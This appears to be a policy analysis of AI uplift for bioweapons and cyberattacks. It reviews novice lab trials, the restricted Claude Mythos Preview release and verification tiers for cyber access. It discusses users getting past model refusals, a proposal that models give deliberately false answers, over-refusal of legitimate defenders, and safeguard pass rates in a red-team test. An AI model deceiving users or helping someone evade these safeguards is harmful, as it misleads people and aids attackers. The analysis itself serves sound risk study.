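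Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore poor evidence that models don't help, but much better evidence against the large effect that most specialists expected. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

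The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The team hadn't specified this analysis before the trial. It also assumes that help with one task is informative about help with another, which is questionable because the group with language models did clearly better at cell culture and slightly worse at assembling DNA.

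GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the effect of AI enabling another 10 in every 100 science graduates both to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and to plan a worrying attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of novices succeeded without models, and 2.62 times that is about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 percentage points. So the trial's main result can't quite rule out a rise as large as the one in GovAI's scenario.

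But a ten-point rise on Active Site's tasks would mean much less than the same rise on influenza. The stand-in virus is simpler to build than influenza, and nobody in the trial had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one project. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Their judgement concerns a hypothetical result, but it suggests that even people who take the risk seriously don't expect outbreaks to increase in proportion to laboratory skill.

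Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that specialists disagreed widely beforehand about how much a beginner could do with the internet alone. Five of the participants without a model, about one in fifteen, completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and no restriction on language models affects what those people can do.

### Novices with models on written problems

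Models helped far more on written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one long computer-based task under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

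SecureBio designed one of the eight problem sets, the Virology Capabilities Test. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find by searching the web. Test-takers have to pick out every correct statement from a list, so guessing rarely works. Novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models. Expert virologists without models scored 22.2%.

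Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, but accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is a very large gain, though most answers were still wrong.

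Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which there were expert scores. The novices had an advantage, though, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On the fourth test, in molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%.

The one clear failure was a long virology exercise, in which people with models did no better than people without them (53.4% against 58.2%). Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret it but not find it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. But if their explanation is right, much of the models' benefit elsewhere came from helping people find the relevant knowledge faster.

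Refusals seem to have made little difference. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Language models calculated that figure from participants' written responses, and it includes anyone who didn't mention difficulty, so it doesn't measure how often participants evaded the safeguards. Participants could also switch between several companies' models. SecureBio has since found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests, but a person who can ask another company's model loses little when one refuses.

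Scale AI suggests that developers might deter misuse better by giving plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions, since people easily recognise refusals and work around them. This is a bad idea as long as safeguards also flag harmless requests. An honest student who gets a refusal can ask a supervisor, but one who gets a convincing false answer may waste a month on it or get hurt.

### Why written tests and bench work diverge

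The two studies used many of the same models, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Chance doesn't explain it well either, because the written study's interval for the ratio of success rates, roughly 2.4 to 5.3, barely overlaps with the Active Site interval for a typical task.

One reason is that the expert who writes a good test question has already done part of the work by deciding that something is wrong, picking out the relevant facts and describing them in the right terms. A beginner at the bench must first notice that the cells look unhealthy, and may not know which detail to mention. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that, because experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, its results are weaker evidence of what a model can do for someone who wouldn't know how to ask them.

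Another possible explanation is that words are a poor way to teach some skills. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any individual model. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory, where one wrong choice can spoil everything that depends on it, than in a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used them submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct no more often than those of people without the models.

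Skill in using the models probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. Some participants in the written study had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts, yet participants with models often did worse than a model working alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices with models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of those who had models never uploaded an image for analysis. Practised users might therefore gain much more, although people who used the models more heavily were no more successful at cell culture.

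In a smaller laboratory study, novices appeared to benefit more from a model's help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in four.

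After a second attempt, four of the five participants with the model had succeeded. The paper says three of the five without it also succeeded, but its own counts add up to two. Specialists gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. The observations are more useful than these rates. Participants said o1's long, detailed answers slowed them down, and in early sessions a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

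### Whether a novice can spot bad advice

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, argues that the debate overrates instructions. The argument starts from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people can't fully put into words. Written instructions leave it out, and they need adapting to local equipment and conditions. People without training in the field, who most need a model's help, can neither make those adaptations nor tell whether the instructions are correct.

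Her main historical example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had professional staff, state support, and extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, yet it took five years to produce it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years.

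The written study supports her on judgement. When participants with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Participants without models were right about 35% of the time when they were equally sure, so the models improved participants' judgement. But it was still poor, even though 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them.

The cell culture result counts against the stronger form of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Specialists had expected this task to be hard for beginners because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the beginners who had only the internet succeeded, which suggests that a patient beginner with videos and unlimited attempts can acquire at least some tacit knowledge. She could fairly answer that growing cells in a well-stocked laboratory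 is far from making a weapon, which also requires processing, larger-scale production and a means of dissemination, each with its own skills. None of the trials had beginners attempt those later stages in a laboratory.

Beginners can also spot some mistakes, such as an instruction to press a red button that the machine doesn't have. The errors that threaten the project look reasonable and show up only days later, when a beginner has no idea which of his many decisions was wrong.

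The usual reply to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that newer models make fewer mistakes, so the user's inability to spot them matters less. An example with invented figures supports this reply. If a project depends on 20 instructions, the user can't recognise a wrong one, and 5% of instructions are wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A user who kept the worse model but learned to catch half its mistakes would have only about a 60% chance.

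Models have improved on written tests. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test to well above it within a year. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published test report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 57.4%, against 22.1% for experts. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology tools such as Biomni Lab now make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Errors of these kinds held people back in the DNA assembly task, so repeating the trial with current tools might give a noticeably different result there, although a better sequence would not help a beginner who contaminates samples.

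### People who already have some training

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that users need knowledge to judge a model's advice, people with some knowledge should gain more from it than novices. She accepts that experts can better interpret the advice, though they would still have to test it in the laboratory. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours that safety testing has focused too much on novices, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful subjects. He thinks the greater danger comes from people who have some skill but not enough to succeed alone.

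In early 2024 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people answer questions about creating a biological threat. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now very old.

Anthropic has done the most work of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. In a later Anthropic test, biologists with doctorates did a written task about reconstructing a virus and scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone.

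In 2026 Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on writing a virology protocol and one on planning a biological catastrophe. In the first, graders counted each protocol's critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to stop it from working. People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and people with only the internet averaged 11.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In the catastrophe trial, according to *Section 2*, no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

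These figures also don't show a steady decline in errors with newer models. Participants' protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with its successor, Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The groups were small, so differences between them could easily have produced both the rise and the fall.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team needs to develop a novel weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, notes that this conclusion depends mostly on exercises with people, in which the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and its technical advice was not well calibrated. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* gives a reason to expect change. Language models that write code and carry out long tasks can now operate specialised biological design software,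 so the same system can help beginners use experts' tools and help experts design things they previously could not.

All these trials of trained biologists tested only written work. Nobody seems to have published a bench trial of how much models help such people, although results for this group would matter most to vetting. A check on qualifications would exclude undergraduates like those in the Active Site trial and admit people who may gain more from the models. If the written results carry over to the bench, a degree is a poor reason to lift a biology block, and supervision by an employer is a better one.

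Such a trial would be difficult because, as Righetti observes in his post for METR, experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the work is new. Money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run a trial well. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for one leading set of written biology tests, but four such people worked on it for over a year.

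Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker written tests of each model released in between. Developers would build safeguards in advance and tighten them if a trial showed this was necessary. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, and to periods when a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial but has given no date.

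## Claude Mythos Preview, given to software defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it had no plans to make the model generally available, and gave it to selected organisations that build or maintain important software. This is the clearest case of a defenders-first release, and it has already produced a good deal of evidence because a model's help is easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology. The owner of a program can test a reported flaw directly, without eight weeks of laboratory sessions.

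### Partners, money and reasons

The programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. They were to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read private files, and an exploit is a program or series of steps that takes advantage of one.

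Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, so less than 4% of the support was cash that could pay programmers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further $35 million fund, added in August, for groups that help open-source projects repair their software. This fund also consists of credits.

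On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. All of them met a test given in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which Anthropic admitted were not well represented in the first group.

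Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The company also believed that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It expected rivals to build similar models soon, so it wanted the owners of important software to fix their vulnerabilities first. Meanwhile, it planned to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model.

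### Independent evidence of the capability

When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the product. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who has followed the programme since April, wondered early on whether it was mostly marketing.

The best evidence against that suspicion comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. On a 32-step range, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. Chance alone would produce an improvement that large about one time in five, so the rise is weak evidence that the model got better. It is more significant that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. A simulation can't show how it would fare against a company whose staff detect and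 remove intruders.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared results from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits. Its lead in finding flaws, a separate skill, is less clear. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cites an experiment by Aisle, a company that sells software repair. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code containing one of Anthropic's best-known discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, so the models didn't have to search the rest of the system, and detecting a flaw doesn't require building a working exploit.

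The two findings are compatible, and together they make a restriction look more reasonable, because attackers need exploits while defenders can often fix a flaw without one. Defenders still lose something, since a working exploit is the quickest way to convince a busy programmer that a flaw is serious.

### Three conditions for a useful head start

A defenders-first release works if defenders find flaws before attackers can, if people write and install the fixes in time, and if access doesn't leak. For a single flaw, the first two conditions amount to

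F + R + I < H

where F is the time defenders take to find the flaw, R the time to write a repair, I the time until users install it, and H the head start. A leak shortens H, perhaps to nothing. A model that is good at finding flaws mainly reduces F.

### Whether defenders found the flaws first

Mythos Preview found flaws that people had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

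Anthropic wrote in its May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity.

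The larger figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of organisations that supplied data at 33. About 200 had joined by then. For Anthropic to be right, the other 170 or so, most of which had joined only in June, must have found about four-fifths as many flaws each as the 33 did. This seems optimistic, especially if organisations with good results were more willing to reply.

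None of these counts shows that defenders reached the flaws before attackers did. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) comes closest to testing this. By 9 November, Garrity had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But the number would also be small if the head start had worked, since owners who repair a flaw before publication leave attackers less to exploit. The count therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

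Anthropic's count of duplicate findings does not show whether others discovered the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck had warned in June that other researchers, and perhaps attackers, would discover many of the flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue. Garrity thought the more than 1,600 findings marked as duplicates by November confirmed this warning, but he appears to have misread the label. Some of the 419 findings that Anthropic withdrew may have been flaws already known to others, but findings are also withdrawn for other reasons.

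### Whether the repairs came in time

Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 released patches, compared with more than 134,000 vulnerabilities. That is about 7 patches per 100 vulnerabilities, though one patch can fix several.

The record is more detailed for open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its own scanning has found. These findings are separate from the partners' 129,000. On 2 November, the dashboard showed the following:

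| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Even if they wrote all 629 patches after the April launch, they averaged only about 90 a month. At that pace, the remaining reports would take about four years. The work will probably take somewhat less time, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports will turn out to be wrong.

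VulnCheck reports only 217 fixes, the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That is almost certainly too low. The dashboard's total includes patches that maintainers released whether or not they answered the report, and it fits better with the 442 catalogue entries that Garrity himself traced. Either number supports his main complaint. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible vulnerabilities, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

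By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found these data suspicious and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is normal, because publishing it would help attackers. Anthropic usually waits 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing details. But the patch rate was still low after the first 90 days.

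The shortage is mostly of people to check and fix the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, already dealing with many worthless reports written by other people's AI models, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic is short of reviewers too. As of October, it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic also launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

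This moves the work to the people who have the least time for it. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. VulnCheck counted 34 reports on curl, of which he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and left nine to assess. Anthropic's much higher figure, 94.2% of findings confirmed as real by reviewers, covers only findings that outside firms had checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. One carefully maintained project can't represent all the others, but maintainers should still expect unchecked reports to waste their time fairly often.

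Mythos Preview's severity ratings call for the same caution. Reviewers checked 1,752 suspected open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical.

Organisations that own their code do better at patching it. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They didn't have to persuade an overworked outside maintainer to accept a report. The comparison also suggests that a less capable model may be more useful to someone who can repair the code than Mythos Preview is to someone who can't.

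A patch protects nobody until users install it, and Anthropic has no count of installations. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write that administrators must test each patch first because a bad one can stop the systems it was meant to protect, and they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt write that patching everything is often unnecessary, and that it disrupts hospitals and utilities, which need their systems to run all day. They recommend choosing what to patch according to what attackers are actually doing, and using other protections where a patch isn't feasible.

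Faster discovery can even make these operators less safe for a while. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A hospital that can't install the patch until its next maintenance window is meanwhile running software with a flaw that attackers can now find.

### Whether access leaked

Limiting the model to selected defenders makes each of them a target. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt observe that the arrangement is only as secure as the developer's own systems, the contractors who support it and every partner organisation. Adding partners protects more software but also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200.

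Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards before they get the model. The company had a security lapse of its own before the launch, when a draft announcement of Mythos leaked through a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The leak exposed information about the model but didn't give anyone access to it. Anthropic didn't say in its May and June updates whether anyone outside the programme had used the model, so the updates aren't evidence that the third condition held.

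Thieves could also target the descriptions of thousands of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic and its partners hold. A thief with that list would hardly need Mythos Preview. For findings it has yet to disclose, Anthropic's public ledger shows only a hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the details but lets anyone check later that they haven't changed. The hashes don't protect the files that contain those details.

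### Differential access

The idea behind Glasswing predates the programme. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set it out in 2025 in *Asymmetry by Design* and called it "differential access", meaning access that favours defenders. The framework offers developers three approaches, and the choice depends mainly on how dangerous the capability is.

- Promote access. Developers spread lower-risk capabilities widely and encourage important defenders to adopt them.
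- Manage access. For medium-risk capabilities, developers control distribution and give some defenders priority.
- Deny by default. Developers give higher-risk capabilities only to select defenders.

Glasswing fits the third approach. The 2025 report had proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became launch partners. Each approach gives defenders access, so the framework does not support withholding a model from everyone as a defensive measure.

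Restricting access to a model slows attackers but doesn't in itself strengthen defences. In June 2026, two months after the launch, Ee and Kraprayoon argued that developers had focused too much on slowing attackers. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to make a vaccine but achieves little if nobody makes one. A hospital needs staff who can supervise a new tool, money to pay them and a way to fit the tool into its work without interrupting care. It competes for those staff with banks that pay more. Security vendors have little reason to build products for such small and varied customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for tools and send engineers to work inside the organisations that need them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals and simulated hospital networks to test them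 on.

Cost is a further obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want government programmes to include cheaper ones. Glasswing's results support both papers, because even at some of the best-staffed software organisations in the world, flaws were fixed far more slowly than they were found.

Ee and Kraprayoon admit that restricting access delays the model's other benefits, creates a divide between organisations that have the model and those that don't, and makes a developer's claims about its model harder for outsiders to verify.

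### The objection that delay leaves hospitals and utilities exposed

The R Street Institute rejects tiered access altogether. It argues that the longer banks, hospitals and utilities wait for the best tools, the longer they stay vulnerable to attackers who won't wait. It also argues that selection favours large, well-known firms, which can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to keep their access. R Street sees the practice spreading and points to OpenAI, which first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a vetted group that overlapped with Anthropic's. Google has since restricted the first release of Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model.

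R Street argues that equal access favours the defender. If a bank and a thief have the same model, the bank can continuously scan its own source code and permanently repair each flaw it finds, while the thief must find one the bank has not yet fixed.

This argument works well for a bank that writes its own software and has staff to fix it. It fails elsewhere because, as Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out, attackers have stronger incentives than most defenders to adopt new tools and face fewer obstacles. A criminal can try a new model the evening it is released and loses little if it doesn't work, while a hospital has to consider whether using it will disrupt care on the wards.

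R Street also claims that attackers can already get open-weight models that rival Mythos at finding some flaws. If so, excluded defenders can use those models too, and the restriction harms them less than R Street fears. If Mythos Preview is much better, defenders lose more by waiting for it, but attackers would too. The objection is strongest for small security firms and independent researchers, who could use the model at once. In October Anthropic opened a tiered programme to some of them and folded Glasswing into it.

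The hospital's case is different, because it mostly runs software that other companies wrote, and Glasswing gave some of those companies the model in April. From its own first day in the programme, the hospital could have used someone to install the patches.

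## Verification tiers for cybersecurity work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing. The programme that absorbed it on 6 October 2026 takes applications, and OpenAI has run a similar one since February. Both companies block some cybersecurity uses of the models they sell to the public, and lift some of those blocks for users who pass a check. A small security firm no longer needs an invitation, but it has to satisfy a private company about its work and the security of its accounts.

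### From application to withdrawal

At Anthropic, an owner or administrator applies once for the whole organisation. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work, and attest that it protects its accounts in certain ways. They must also verify their own identity. People applying for themselves show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie.

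According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organisation fills in a form and the identity-checking company Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device whose login credential can't be copied.

After approval, an administrator usually has to turn on the exemption for specific people or projects before any blocks are lifted. This keeps the exemption from colleagues who don't need it and from the organisation's own customers. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, it applies to every user.

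The exemption covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic keeps its biology blocks in every tier, along with its bans on extortion, physical damage, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system until it stops working.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default people review what its automated monitors flag. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic keeps traffic on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days and says it won't train new models on that traffic. Organisations exempt from retention for those models can also use the verification programme without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, as it announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

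Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI withdraws approval from individuals who turn off its required account security. To regain approval, they must verify their identity again, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it will readmit them.

### Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access

Anthropic's programme had a single level of access before October and now has three. The middle level is named after red teams, which are groups that, with permission, attack an organisation's systems to find their weaknesses.

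| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
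| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Defense Access is meant for security teams, volunteers who maintain open-source software, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. It also covers most operators of critical infrastructure. A power company that wants to investigate an intrusion doesn't qualify for Specialized Access merely because it runs a power grid.

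For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a discovery in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent client reference or report. The organisation must also attest that it conducts background checks, controls its devices and limits outgoing network traffic.

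Specialized Access has the fewest blocks. Anthropic reviews each new applicant with the US government, and the applicant must show which authorised work the Red Team tier would prevent. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing members moved into this tier without reapproval for the models they already used. Many of them had joined to repair their own code, which would ordinarily put a new applicant in the Defense tier, so they face fewer blocks than newcomers doing the same work.

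The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for refusal unrelated to misconduct. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Honest defenders in some countries may therefore be refused because of their country's laws.

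### Anthropic's test of the gates

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges that require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Runs blocked | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 |
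| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The tiers clearly behave differently, and because the model was the same throughout, the blocks account for nearly all of the difference. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, practically the same as the 68% in the Red Team tier. An attacker who got into that tier would therefore have full use of the model on these tasks.

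Four attempts succeeded under Defense Access. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a user would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. This probably overstates the danger, because all four successes may have come from one or two easy challenges, and repeated blocked attempts show up in the logs. But the Defense tier then depends on someone reading those logs. The reported results also don't cover attempts to disguise the requests, which a real attacker would certainly make.

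They also do not show how often the safeguards stop honest defenders. Measuring that would require a set of ordinary defensive tasks, such as analysing malware found on a hospital computer. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work.

ETV Bharat reports that the results made Anthropic confident it could share advanced capabilities safely with more defenders. The results support confidence in the software that separates the tiers, but they provide no evidence about the people Anthropic admits, because no applicant took part in the test.

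### OpenAI's programme from February to November 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI wanted to check users as well as prompts because restrictions based on prompts alone had hindered honest work. The company also invited some security teams to request access to more permissive models and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

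In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes it as an answer to Mythos Preview, with broader access for verified defenders. The first participants OpenAI named in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) don't seem very representative of a broader public, since eight of the 17 were banks or asset managers. But several smaller security companies received credits, and the American and British government testing institutes got the model for evaluation.

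OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removed the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that all the leading models had been refusing many defenders' requests at high rates.

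Daybreak Blue did little to increase access to help with the most advanced work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of how often each model would answer requests about tasks such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Removing Sol's outer safeguards made almost no difference because OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse such requests.

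In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A security tester could use the tool to show a client how exposed its staff are, but a thief could use it to take over their accounts.

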